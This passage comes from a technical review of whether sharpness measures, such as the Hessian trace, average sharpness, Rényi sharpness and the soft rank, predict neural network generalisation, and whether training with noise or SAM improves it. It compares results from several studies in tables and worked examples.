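The answer is that the rate leaves out every pair on which the two measures disagree. We can work out how many pairs remain. Suppose the two measures have contradiction ratios $c_1$ and $c_2$ alone, they agree on a share $s$ of all pairs, and a share $q$ of those are wrong. When the measures disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and when they agree and are wrong, both are. Without ties, therefore,

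$$c_1+c_2=(1-s)+2qs,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{1-c_1-c_2}{1-2q}.$$

For the trace and the function norm on ResNet18, this gives $s=0.19$. The 1.2% is one mistake in 84 pairs, and the method has nothing to offer on the other 351. With average sharpness in place of the trace, it makes four mistakes in 273 pairs. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Setting | With trace: pairs compared | With trace: wrong | With average sharpness: pairs compared | With average sharpness: wrong |
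|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, SGD | 19% | 1.2% | 63% | 1.5% |
| VGG13, SGD | 15% | 8.2% | 58% | 2.8% |
| ResNet18, AdamW | 16% | 44.1% | 45% | 3.6% |
| Vision transformer | 17% | 40.6% | 76% | 9.4% |
| WideResNet, no normalisation | 29% | 27.7% | 66% | 31.3% |
| Six settings pooled | 43% | 2.2% | 63% | 2.7% |

Average sharpness is therefore much more useful than the trace in these combinations, even where the published rates are about equal. In straight-line fits, which use every network, average sharpness also explains more of the variation in the gap than the trace does in eleven of the twelve settings when each measure is combined with the function norm. The exception is again WideResNet without batch normalisation.

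Combining two measures lowers the error rate partly because the method skips the pairs on which they disagree. Suppose two measures are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%, so the method skips the other 32% and the Pareto rate is $4/68$, or about 6%, though neither measure has improved. For ResNet18 with SGD, independent mistakes would give about 5% for average sharpness and the function norm. The actual rate is 1.5%, so the combination does help there, but by less than a comparison with the measures' separate error rates of 13.3% and 25.7% suggests.

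The last row of the table pools 223 networks from six settings, covering three types of network with and without batch normalisation and two datasets. This is a hard test because a measure can rank networks well within each architecture but have different typical values across architectures. Most of the combined accuracy comes from the function norm, which alone puts only 10.2% of all pairs in the wrong order, compared with 30.3% for average sharpness and 48.5% for the trace. Replacing the function norm with the length of the weights raises the Pareto rate with average sharpness from 2.7% to 30.7%. In a pool of 309 CIFAR-10 networks trained with both optimisers, average sharpness and the function norm are wrong on 6.6% of the pairs compared, but a straight-line fit explains only 32% of the variation in the gap.

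Combining two measures does not always predict better than using one alone. For WideResNet without batch normalisation, the lowest Pareto error rate for any two measures is 27.7%, only slightly below the 29.1% that the function norm achieves alone on all pairs of networks. For ResNet18 with AdamW, the path norm, which sums the squared products of weights along every route from input to output, is wrong on 24.5% of pairs. Combining it with average sharpness raises the error rate to 29.3%, even though the Pareto method can skip pairs.

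The vision transformer results were the most problematic in the earlier version of the paper. After accounting for the function norm, the fitted line had a smaller gap for sharper networks. Many of these transformers had a test loss above 4.6, the loss from giving all 100 classes equal probability. Cheng and colleagues suggest that such extreme overfitting may make the PAC-Bayes bound useless. When they trained the transformers with data augmentation, the test losses were less extreme and the fitted line again had a larger gap for sharper networks, but 15.2% of comparisons were still wrong. They leave open whether better definitions of sharpness and complexity would be enough or whether generalisation depends on some further factor.

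### Why did the trace do well in only one study?

On the same scale, the trace's overall contradiction ratio is about 23% in Bisla and colleagues' study, but 55.4% in Cheng and colleagues' study for the same dataset, a similar network and the same kind of optimiser. The choice of hyperparameters doesn't obviously explain the difference, because the later study varied learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and the trace had done well on most of these in the earlier one. Neither group tested the possible explanations, so those that follow are inferences.

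Training loss seems to be the most likely explanation. Bisla and colleagues compared networks that all had a loss of about 0.01. Cheng and colleagues accepted any loss up to 0.01, so they could have compared a network with a loss of 0.0001 to one with a loss of 0.01.

To see why this matters, take a network with two classes whose output depends on a single weight, equal to the margin between the two scores. A training loss of 0.01 corresponds to a margin of about 4.6, and a loss of 0.0001 to a margin of about 9.2. Suppose that longer training does nothing except double the scores:

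| | Stopped early | Trained longer |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Adaptive Hessian trace | 0.21 | 0.0085 |
| Loss on a test example that is wrong by the same margin | 4.6 | 9.2 |

Both networks make the same mistakes, but the one that trained longer has about one twenty-fifth of the trace and twice the loss on each mistake. It therefore looks much flatter even though its gap in loss is larger. Enough pairs like this would push the trace's contradiction ratio above 50%, and it is above 50% in ten of the twelve settings. Such pairs would affect average sharpness at $\sigma=0.5$ much less, because in this kind of example it hardly changes between margins of 4 and 10.

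*Flatness After All?* offers weak support. It trained small networks for a fixed 200,000 steps instead of stopping at a fixed loss, and approximated the trace using the Fisher information matrix. This approximation predicted the generalisation gap much less well than the logarithm of a determinant, which is less sensitive to the overall scale of the curvature. However, the study also varied the number of training examples and did not measure average sharpness.

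The studies also treated the weights differently. Bisla and colleagues balanced each network and then used the ordinary trace, while Cheng and colleagues seem to have used the adaptive one. Both methods correct for the common rescalings, but they can still rank networks differently because adaptive noise, unlike fixed noise, leaves weights near zero almost unchanged. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, switching between fixed and adaptive noise changed the results for single hyperparameters a great deal but the average only a little. The difference in weight treatment is therefore a less convincing explanation for a ranking that goes from mostly right to mostly wrong.

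The difference in $\sigma$ cannot explain the trace's results, because the trace does not depend on $\sigma$. It could explain why average sharpness predicted only slightly better than the trace in one study and much better in the other. But the two noise scales are more similar than the values 0.01 and 0.5 make them look. In a balanced ResNet18 of width 64, noise with $\sigma=0.01$ has about 24% of the norm of a typical filter in the first block and 68% in the last. Adaptive noise with $\sigma=0.5$ has about 50% of the norm of any filter.

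One experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations. Cheng and colleagues could repeat their training runs and save each network twice, once when the loss first reached 0.01 and once at the end. They would then measure the balanced trace, the adaptive trace and average sharpness at several noise scales on both copies, and compare each measure with the gap in loss and the gap in error rate.

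If the training loss is the cause, both versions of the trace should predict much better on the copies saved at 0.01 than on the final copies, where they should predict the gap in loss less well than the gap in error rate. If the treatment of the weights is the cause, the balanced trace should predict better than the adaptive one on both copies. If average sharpness at large $\sigma$ still predicts much better than both traces at equal loss and for error rates, its advantage would have to come from something other than confidence, such as the shape of the loss farther from the trained weights.

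## Do the measures predict generalisation for transformers and fine-tuned models?

Average sharpness and the Hessian trace mostly do not predict generalisation for these networks. In the main study of them, Kendall's τ between average sharpness and test error ranged from about −0.6 to 0.5, depending on the set of networks, the noise scale and the treatment of the class scores. Flatter networks often had higher test error.

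### Six sets of networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested sharpness on networks closer to those used in practice. One set contains 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They differ in data augmentation, weight decay, dropout and final learning rate, and their test errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%. A second set contains 54 transformers of the same design that were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. A third contains 72 networks: the original CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and 71 copies of it fine-tuned on ImageNet with randomly chosen settings.

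The fourth set is 50 copies of BERT, fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to predict whether one sentence follows from another. They differ only in the random seed, which sets the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples. For comparison with older work, the group also trained 200 ResNet18s and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept those with a training error of at most 1%.

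Within each set, the architecture and the training examples are the same, so sharpness doesn't have to predict the effect of depth or width. This makes the test easier than the one Jiang and colleagues used.

The group's main figures show worst-case sharpness, but the appendices also give average sharpness. For most sets the noise is adaptive and uniform, so each weight changes by a random fraction of its size between $-\rho$ and $\rho$. The variance of that fraction is $\rho^2/3$, so $\rho=0.1$ corresponds to Gaussian noise with $\sigma\approx0.06$. The table gives τ between average sharpness and test error at the smallest and largest noise scales, using either the raw class scores or scores normalised for each example. A positive τ means flatter networks tend to have lower test error.

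| Networks | Raw scores, least noise | Raw scores, most noise | Normalised, least noise | Normalised, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, ImageNet | −0.55 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Transformers, larger ImageNet first | −0.02 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | −0.34 | 0.04 | −0.35 | 0.01 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | −0.36 | −0.20 | 0.18 | −0.46 |
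| Transformers, CIFAR-10 | −0.45 | −0.41 | −0.11 | −0.40 |

The group chose the smallest scale so that the second-order expansion would be accurate. The "least noise" columns therefore also show roughly how well the adaptive Hessian trace would predict generalisation.

The one success was with the transformers trained only on ImageNet. Average sharpness with normalised scores ordered about 73% of pairs correctly, and the flattest networks had low test error. This did not hold for the same architecture with different pre-training. The networks first trained on the larger dataset generalised much better, but their average sharpness was about the same or higher.

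Worst-case sharpness predicted generalisation no better. On the transformers trained only on ImageNet, its τ was between −0.42 and −0.34 with raw scores and between −0.11 and 0.09 with normalised scores. For CLIP it never exceeded 0.20, and for BERT it stayed within about 0.1 of zero.

### Test error or generalisation gap?

These results are for test error, not the gap between test and training error. On CIFAR-10 the two are nearly equal, because every network has a training error near zero. On ImageNet the training errors differ, so the network with the lower test error may not have the smaller gap. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the comparison using the gap for two of the ImageNet sets and found only small changes, but they report this only for worst-case sharpness.

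Cheng and colleagues got a much better result for transformers, with average sharpness ordering about 70% of pairs correctly. The noise scale doesn't explain the difference, because their $\sigma=0.5$ is close to the largest scale in the CIFAR-10 experiments, where τ was −0.41. A more likely reason is that they measured the gap in loss, while the CIFAR-10 experiments used error rates. If average sharpness with large noise works partly by detecting confidence, as suggested earlier, it should do worse on error rates, which matches these results. The two groups also varied different training settings, so this explanation is tentative.

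### Confidence can reverse the ranking

For the transformers trained only on ImageNet, normalising the scores changed τ from −0.55 to 0.46 at the smallest noise scale. The networks and the noise were the same in both cases, so the reversal must come from the size of the scores.

Granziol (2020), in *Flatness is a False Friend*, had described a mechanism that would produce the negative value. Under cross-entropy loss, a network with large weights and a very low loss has a small Hessian. Weight decay keeps the weights smaller, which makes the network sharper even though it generalises better. Granziol confirmed this on handwritten digits and CIFAR-100, with models ranging from logistic regression to wide residual networks. Strong augmentation and dropout could well have the same effect, by making a network less confident on its training images and more accurate on new ones.

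The effect of noise scale fits this too. The largest scale gave a higher τ than the smallest in five of the six sets with raw scores, but a lower τ in five of the six with normalised scores. So the advantage of large noise in Cheng and colleagues' study seems to be limited to cases where confidence most distorts small-noise sharpness.

Invariance to rescaling did not help either. For the ResNets on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues found a τ between 0.14 and 0.28 with fixed Gaussian noise, and between −0.50 and −0.31 with adaptive Gaussian noise and raw scores.

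### Sharpness follows the learning rate

The ResNets were trained with strong augmentation, mixup (which blends pairs of images and their labels), both or neither. Many versions of sharpness ranked the networks well within each of these four groups, but not between groups. A measure can fail overall in this way even if its ranking within each group is perfect. For example, if it ranks two groups of three networks perfectly within each group but in reverse between them, 6 pairs are in the right order and 9 are in the wrong order, so τ = (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

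Within a group, the networks differed mainly in learning rate, and those with higher learning rates were flatter. ResNets with higher learning rates also generalised better, so sharpness appeared to predict generalisation. Transformers with higher learning rates were flatter too, but their sharpness didn't consistently predict test error, even within groups.

In fine-tuning, the same link can work against the conjecture. A high learning rate moves CLIP further from its original weights, which came from a much larger and more varied dataset. The fine-tuned network can then lose accuracy on unusual images. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the CLIP networks on several such collections, including drawings and sculptures (ImageNet-R), photographs chosen because they fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) and objects in odd positions (ObjectNet):

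| Test images | Raw scores, least noise | Raw scores, most noise | Normalised, most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-R | −0.62 | −0.12 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet-A | −0.67 | −0.21 | 0.23 |
| ObjectNet | −0.60 | −0.08 | 0.06 |

In the first column, flatter networks are slightly better on ordinary test images and much worse on the unusual ones. Sharpness depends only on the network and its training data, so each network has the same sharpness in every row. If the networks rank differently on the two kinds of image, no such measure can predict performance on both.

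This link also weakens the older evidence. Momentum, batch size and learning rate have overlapping effects in Bisla and colleagues' study, and Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the overlap to the randomness of the training steps. Weight decay also affects that randomness in networks with normalisation layers.

### Fifty networks that differ only in the seed

The BERT networks don't have this problem because they were all trained with the same settings. If flatness itself improved generalisation, the flatter networks should still tend to do better.

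Lower average sharpness did not go with lower test error for BERT on MNLI. At the two smaller noise scales, the rank correlation τ between average sharpness and test error was about −0.35, with or without normalised scores. For 50 unrelated pairs of values, τ would usually fall within 0.1 of zero, so the sharper networks probably did slightly better. At the largest noise scale, the relationship disappeared. The paper's main text describes the correlation for BERT as weak. This is accurate for worst-case sharpness but understates the average-case results.

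The networks' test errors on MNLI differ very little, so the group also used HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts give wrong answers. In one part of HANS, a sentence reuses the words of another without following from it, and the networks' errors there range from about 45% to 95%. Average sharpness had a τ between −0.58 and −0.16 on this part, so again the sharper networks tended to do better. On another part, which tests a different shortcut, τ for the same networks was positive, between 0.05 and 0.24.

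Other evidence from language is more favourable. As described earlier, da Silva and colleagues' geodesic sharpness had a positive correlation with the generalisation gap for language classifiers. *Flatness After All?* also cites Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that the Hessian trace of the pre-training loss correlated strongly with language models' performance on later tasks. They used the trace differently, to compare networks before fine-tuning, on the loss for their original training task. This may work even if sharpness can't rank the fine-tuned copies of one network.

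### Averaging CLIP with its fine-tuned copies

One remedy for CLIP's loss of accuracy on unusual images after fine-tuning is to take a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights. Only some fine-tuned copies can be averaged with the original to give a model that does much better on such images than the original does. Abdollahpoorrostam (2024), in *In Search of the Successful Interpolation*, asked whether average sharpness could identify those copies.

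The study measured average sharpness with adaptive noise for nine fine-tuned copies of CLIP, at points along each path. Sharpness of the whole network did not predict accuracy on ImageNet-A, and flatter networks were again worse. This measure differs slightly from the one in the rest of the evidence because it used the loss on ImageNet-A rather than the training loss, and its noise scale was 1, which makes a typical change to a weight as large as the weight itself. Noise that strong makes predictions less confident, which can lower the loss on images the network confidently misclassifies. A network could therefore look flat because it was already making many mistakes.

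Abdollahpoorrostam argues that the sharpness of single layers is more informative. In the copies where averaging failed, at least one layer had almost zero sharpness. Setting a random half of the weights in such layers to zero before averaging kept accuracy from collapsing in two of these copies. But the copies where averaging worked also had a layer with almost zero sharpness at the point where accuracy peaked. The detailed plots cover only four copies and give no correlation coefficient, so the claim needs a larger test.

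### A network where the right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues use the diagonal linear network, which appeared earlier in connection with rescaling, to show why no single version of sharpness may work everywhere. With coefficients $\beta_i=u_iv_i$ as before, the training loss is

$$L=\|X(u\odot v)-y\|^2,$$

where each row of $X$ is a training input, $y$ lists the targets, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Suppose that each column of $X$ has length 1 and that the network fits its data perfectly.

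Moving $u_i$ by $\delta$ changes $\beta_i$ by $v_i\delta$ and raises the loss by $v_i^2\delta^2$. The second derivative along $u_i$ is therefore $2v_i^2$, and along $v_i$ it is $2u_i^2$. (The paper omits the factor of 2, which doesn't affect rankings.) If the noise has variance $\sigma^2s_i$ on $u_i$ and $\sigma^2t_i$ on $v_i$, average sharpness is exactly

$$\sum_i\left(\sigma^2s_iv_i^2+\sigma^2t_iu_i^2+\sigma^4s_it_i\right).$$

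For each of the first two terms to give $|\beta_i|=|u_i||v_i|$, we need $s_i=|u_i|/|v_i|$ and $t_i=|v_i|/|u_i|$, which confirms the earlier correction to the paper's printed scalings. For example, with one input, the weights $u=2$, $v=0.5$ and $u=v=1$ both give $\beta=1$. With the corrected scalings, the first two terms add up to $2\sigma^2$ for both networks. With the printed ones, they add up to about $16\sigma^2$ for the first network and $2\sigma^2$ for the second, so the measure would not be invariant to rescaling.

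For $d$ inputs, the corrected result is

$$2\sigma^2\sum_i|\beta_i|+d\sigma^4.$$

The last term is the same for every network, so at any noise scale average sharpness ranks networks by the $\ell_1$ norm of the coefficients (the sum of their absolute values). Here the Hessian trace under the same scaling always gives the same ranking.

Worst-case sharpness with the same scalings is about $2\rho^2\max_i|\beta_i|$ for small $\rho$, if the inputs are also uncorrelated. It depends only on the largest coefficient. (Strictly, only one set of coefficients can fit the data when the inputs are exactly uncorrelated, so this formula is a rough guide for comparing networks. The average-case formula doesn't need that assumption.)

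Of the two earlier networks, with coefficients $(2,0,0,0)$ and $(0.9,0.9,0.9,0.9)$, the first has the smaller $\ell_1$ norm, so it is flatter on average. Average sharpness therefore ranks them correctly if only a few inputs matter. The second network is flatter in the worst case because its largest coefficient is smaller, 0.9 against 2. Worst-case sharpness gives the right ranking if the true answer depends a little on every input.

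In the group's experiment on a sparse problem, the ordinary trace predicted test loss less well than the rescaled one. The rescaled trace and the rescaled top eigenvalue could move in opposite directions, and choosing the right one required knowing that the true coefficients were sparse. Nobody has comparable knowledge about ImageNet, and the example doesn't show which measure would work there.

*Beyond Sharpness* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the structure of the gradient noise, which it calls nonuniformity, guides training to better solutions than sharpness does in both sparse regression and transfer learning.

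### Does the spread of the eigenvalues matter more than their sum?

*Rényi Sharpness* blames the trace for ignoring how curvature is distributed over directions. Its proposal is to divide each Hessian eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ by the trace, so that the results $p_i$ add up to 1 like probabilities, and then to compute the Rényi entropy:

$$H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_ip_i^\alpha .$$

Entropy is highest when all the eigenvalues are equal. Rényi sharpness is minus the entropy, so it is highest when a few directions have nearly all the curvature. The order $\alpha$ controls how much the largest eigenvalues count.

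With $\alpha=2$, eigenvalues of 4 and 4 give a Rényi sharpness of −0.69, and eigenvalues of 7 and 1 give −0.25, although the trace is 8 in both cases. Eigenvalues of 0.04 and 0.04 also give −0.69, because Rényi sharpness doesn't depend on the total curvature. Average sharpness at small noise depends only on this total, so if the proposal is right, neither it nor the trace contains the information that matters.

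The tested networks differed in learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and were trained with SGD or Adam. The table gives τ between each measure and the gap in loss. The average-sharpness column is a "PAC-Bayes flatness" measure computed with Dziugaite and colleagues' code. This measure appears to be the $1/\sigma^2$ that Jiang and colleagues used.

| Networks | Hessian trace | Average sharpness, fixed noise | Rényi sharpness, all layers |
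|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | −0.05 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | −0.65 | −0.39 | 0.68 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | −0.54 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 | −0.32 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, TinyImageNet | −0.76 | −0.53 | 0.83 |

Average sharpness does better than the trace in all six rows, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' study. However, its correlation with generalisation has the wrong sign in two rows, including the one for transformers. The correlation for Rényi sharpness is positive in every row, and for single layers of the transformer it ranges from 0.45 to 0.79.

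Part of that lead comes from tuning. For each result, the study tried about 30 values of $\alpha$ and reported the one with the highest correlation, while the trace has no parameter to tune. Tuning can't explain the whole lead, because neighbouring values of $\alpha$ give similar rankings, and the fixed values 0.5 and 1.5 also worked well across tasks.

The use of two optimisers is a bigger concern. The reported correlations for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 imply 30 networks, and the listed settings suggest that 15 were trained with each optimiser. If all the networks from one optimiser had larger generalisation gaps than all those from the other, a measure that only separated the two groups would order 225 of the 435 pairs correctly and the rest at random, giving a τ of about 0.52. That is higher than the 0.48 reported for all layers, but lower than the values for most single layers.

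Training also ran for a fixed number of epochs, so the networks probably differed in training loss. As a classifier becomes more confident, a few difficult examples come to account for most of the curvature, which should make the eigenvalues more uneven. Rényi sharpness could therefore rise with confidence, as the gap in loss does, and this would explain some of the correlation between them. Results for the gap in error rates would show how much.

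The theory behind the measure is weak. It starts from a PAC-Bayes bound that grows with the logarithm of the determinant of $H$. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, so for a fixed trace it is largest when they are equal. For example, eigenvalues of 4 and 4 give 16, while 7 and 1 give 7. The original bound is therefore lower for an uneven spectrum. *Rényi Sharpness* replaces the logarithm of the determinant with a much larger upper bound and treats the trace as a constant, which makes the new bound lower for an even spectrum. The new bound is still valid for a fixed trace, but it gives no reason to expect networks with an uneven spectrum to generalise worse.

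### Counting curved directions

*Flatness After All?* proposes a different replacement for the trace, the soft rank:

$$\operatorname{rank}_\lambda(H)=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay coefficient. A direction with much more curvature than $\lambda$ counts as almost 1, and one with much less counts as almost 0. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions that the training data determine.

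The argument for it comes from classical statistics and improves on the picture of a shifted test loss. Consider one direction with curvature $h$ and $n$ training examples. The average gradient over the training set differs randomly from the average over all possible examples. If the network's predicted probabilities match the true frequencies (that is, if it is calibrated), this difference has variance of about $h/n$. The minimum shifts by the difference divided by $h$, so the mean squared shift is $1/(nh)$. This raises the test loss by half the curvature times the mean squared shift, which is $1/(2n)$, and the training loss is too low by the same amount. The direction therefore adds $1/n$ to the gap between test and training loss whatever its curvature, because the smaller shift in a sharper direction cancels the higher curvature.

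Without weight decay, the expected gap is then the number of curved directions divided by $n$. Weight decay limits how far the weights move along weakly curved directions, so the soft rank replaces the count. In the earlier example, the Hessian has ten eigenvalues of 10 and 10,000 of 0.01. The ten large eigenvalues supply half of the trace, but with $\lambda=0.0005$ they contribute only 10 of the soft rank of about 9,534. With 50,000 training examples, the predicted gap is about 0.19.

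The tests used fully connected networks with one or two layers and a three-layer convolutional network on three image datasets, with the Fisher information matrix in place of the Hessian. The correlation (τ) with the generalisation gap was 0.84 for the soft rank, 0.28 for the trace and 0.08 for the top eigenvalue. A version of the soft rank that uses only the diagonal of the matrix, which takes less compute, reached 0.68. However, the soft rank formula contains the weight decay coefficient, which the experiments varied. More weight decay automatically lowers the soft rank and often shrinks the gap, so some of the correlation may come from weight decay rather than curvature.

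The soft rank's main limitation is that it assumes the network is calibrated. For an uncalibrated network, one has to multiply the soft rank by the ratio of the network's squared error to its own uncertainty. *Flatness After All?* proves that if every training example gets a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$ for the right class, this ratio is at most $2\epsilon$ on the training set. On test data it can be much larger, for example about 2,000 for a network that is wrong on 20% of test images and always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9999. The test ratio can't be determined from the training data, and the soft rank did become less accurate as overfitting increased. It should be least reliable for networks trained to almost zero loss, like those in most studies of sharpness.

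The two proposals also contradict each other. With $\lambda=1$, eigenvalues of 4 and 4 give a soft rank of 1.6, and eigenvalues of 7 and 1 give about 1.4. The soft rank therefore predicts a larger generalisation gap for the even spectrum, while Rényi sharpness predicts a larger one for the uneven spectrum. Both measures can still correlate with the gap in their own experiments, because real networks differ in both the total curvature and its spread, and the soft rank depends on both. Neither study computed the other's measure, and the soft rank was not tested on transformers.

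## Does lowering either quantity during training improve generalisation?

Lowering either quantity during training often improves generalisation, but not reliably. Training methods designed to lower average sharpness or the Hessian trace raised test accuracy by up to 11.5 percentage points in some experiments, but in others accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. A larger drop in the measure does not always bring a larger gain in accuracy, and some of the flatter networks were less accurate than sharper ones.

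### Training on noisy weights

The simplest of these methods draws fresh noise $\varepsilon$ at every training step, computes the gradient of the training loss at $w+\varepsilon$, and uses that gradient to update $w$. Averaged over the noise, it is the gradient of

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon[L(w+\varepsilon)] = L(w)+S_\sigma(w),$$

so the method descends on the training loss plus average sharpness. For small noise, this is the training loss plus $\sigma^2/2$ times the Hessian trace.

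Take the earlier network with one hidden unit and training loss $5(ab-1)^2$. Ordinary gradient descent stops at whichever pair with $ab=1$ it reaches. With noise, the average loss is

$$5(ab-1)^2+5\sigma^2(a^2+b^2)+5\sigma^4 .$$

Among pairs with $ab=1$, the middle term is lowest at $a=b=1$, so a network that has reached $a=2$, $b=0.5$ keeps moving towards equal weights. It ends slightly short of a perfect fit because the average loss is lowest at $ab=1-\sigma^2$, or 0.99 for $\sigma=0.1$.

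*How to Escape Sharp Minima with Random Perturbations* (Ahn, Jadbabaie and Sra, 2024) proves that a version of this method finds flat minima in general. Starting near a set of minima, the method approaches a point where small moves along the set no longer change the trace. It reaches accuracy $\epsilon$ in a number of steps at most proportional to $1/\epsilon^3$. The proof requires a loss with four continuous derivatives, which ReLU networks lack, and it does not cover test performance.

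### Sharpness-aware minimisation

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020) introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the method usually compared with those that lower average sharpness or the Hessian trace. SAM is meant to lower the worst-case loss within a distance $\rho$ of the weights. Finding the true worst case takes too much computation, so SAM moves a distance $\rho$ along the gradient, computes a second gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. Each step takes about twice as long as an ordinary training step because the two gradients must be computed one after the other.

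SAM's theoretical justification favours training on noisy weights over minimising the worst-case loss. Williams and Roberts (2023) point out in *G-TRACER* that SAM's PAC-Bayes bound starts with the average training loss under Gaussian noise, then replaces it with the worst-case loss, which makes the bound looser. They ask why the worst case should help more than the average it replaced. If the bound explained SAM's success, training on noisy weights should do at least as well as SAM.

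SAM may also lower the trace. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* proves that SAM minimises worst-case sharpness when each step uses the whole training set, but average sharpness when each step uses a single example. In practice, batch sizes fall between these two extremes, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features* (2023) describes small batches as essential to SAM's gains. When SAM improves generalisation, lower worst-case sharpness may therefore not be the only cause.

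### Plain and paired noise in fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues tested noise on a pretrained ResNet-34, which they fine-tuned to recognise aircraft models, indoor scenes and eye diseases. The plain method used one draw of Gaussian noise per step. The paired method averaged the gradients at $w+\varepsilon$ and $w-\varepsilon$. They chose $\sigma$ from 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012 by cross-validation and averaged five runs:

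| Images | Test accuracy: SGD | Plain noise | Paired noise | Training accuracy: SGD | Plain noise | Paired noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 59.8% | 60.4% | 62.3% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| Indoor scenes | 76.0% | 76.3% | 77.4% | 100.0% | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| Retina | 61.7% | 62.3% | 66.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Plain noise improved accuracy by at most 0.6 points, which is about the size of the variation between runs. Paired noise improved it by between 1.4 and 4.9 points. The largest improvement was on the retina images, but that test set has only 250 images, so 4.9 points is about 12 images.

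The gap between training and test accuracy shrank by more than test accuracy rose, so the gap alone would exaggerate the benefit. For aircraft, it fell from 40.2 points with SGD to 33.5 with paired noise. Of that 6.7-point drop, 2.5 points came from higher test accuracy and 4.2 from lower training accuracy.

A larger comparison used six datasets and included SAM:

| Images | Trace: SGD | SAM | Paired noise | Test accuracy: SGD | SAM | Paired noise |
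|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,128 | 2,429 | 1,728 | 96.1% | 97.0% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13,188 | 9,227 | 5,244 | 82.8% | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| Aircraft | 5,471 | 4,499 | 3,678 | 60.5% | 62.3% | 63.2% |
| Caltech-256 | 3,674 | 3,285 | 2,958 | 80.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Indoor scenes | 3,629 | 3,159 | 2,737 | 76.7% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| Retina | 28,607 | 15,444 | 10,970 | 62.2% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

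Paired noise gave a lower trace and higher accuracy than SAM on every dataset, with the same amount of computation. It also beat SGD on five. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, SGD had the highest trace and the highest accuracy. (The aircraft results differ from those in the first table. SGD's 60.5% here is above the 60.4% for plain noise there, so the small gain from plain noise may not be real.)

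Paired noise also helped when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on commonsense questions. The trace was 372 with SGD, 288 with SAM and 208 with paired noise, and test accuracy was 27.7%, 32.7% and 39.2% respectively.

### Why would pairing help?

Both noise methods have the same expected objective, so pairing can matter only through the randomness of the steps. For a single draw, the gradient at the noisy weights is

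$$\nabla L(w+\varepsilon)\approx g+H\varepsilon+\tfrac12\nabla_w\big(\varepsilon^\top H\varepsilon\big).$$

The last term is the useful one because its average is the gradient of the trace penalty. The middle term averages to zero but is usually much larger. In the one-unit network at $a=2$, $b=0.5$ with $\sigma=0.1$, $H\varepsilon$ has a typical length of 4.25, while the gradient of the penalty has a length of 0.21. Averaging two independent draws would reduce the typical length of the middle term to about 3.0. Averaging a plus-minus pair removes that term completely, just as it removed the gradient term from the trace estimate.

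The middle term keeps the weights moving even at a minimum. On a quadratic loss with curvature $h$ in some direction and learning rate $\eta$, plain noise makes the weights fluctuate along that direction with variance

$$\frac{\eta h}{2-\eta h}\,\sigma^2 ,$$

which is the full $\sigma^2$ when $\eta h=1$. Paired noise causes no fluctuation on a quadratic loss.

Training accuracy was lower with pairing on two of the three datasets, although one would expect a better fit to the training data if pairing helped only by removing this fluctuation. Zhang and colleagues think that pairing regularises more strongly because it estimates the penalty better, and the final trace was 10.6% lower than with plain noise. This explanation is incomplete, because extra randomness does not weaken a penalty on average. They also used a momentum of 0.99, which averages over roughly the last 100 steps and should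 already remove much of the randomness.

They checked that the benefit wasn't just due to the second gradient. Pairing was 3.6 points better on average than plain noise with two independent draws per step. Oddly, this is more than its average lead of 2.4 points over plain noise with a single draw in the first table. Either the two averages cover different datasets, or a second draw made plain noise worse. Comparing the noisy training loss $L+S_\sigma$ under the two methods would show whether pairing minimises their shared objective better.

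### Noise when training from scratch

Bisla and colleagues had more success with unpaired noise. Their method adds more noise to filters with larger weights and increases the noise as training goes on. It also splits each batch into several parts and draws separate noise for each, so it needs no extra gradient computations. On one wide residual network, a step took 0.115 seconds with two parts, compared with 0.100 for SGD and 0.202 for SAM.

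Later studies were less favourable. Li, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, used similar noise and found that it usually trailed SAM. Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, wanted networks that would work on analogue chips, where hardware errors disturb the weights. They also measured accuracy without such errors:

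| Study | Network and data | SGD | Noise | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisla and colleagues | ResNet18, CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 61.7% | 70.0% | 63.8% |
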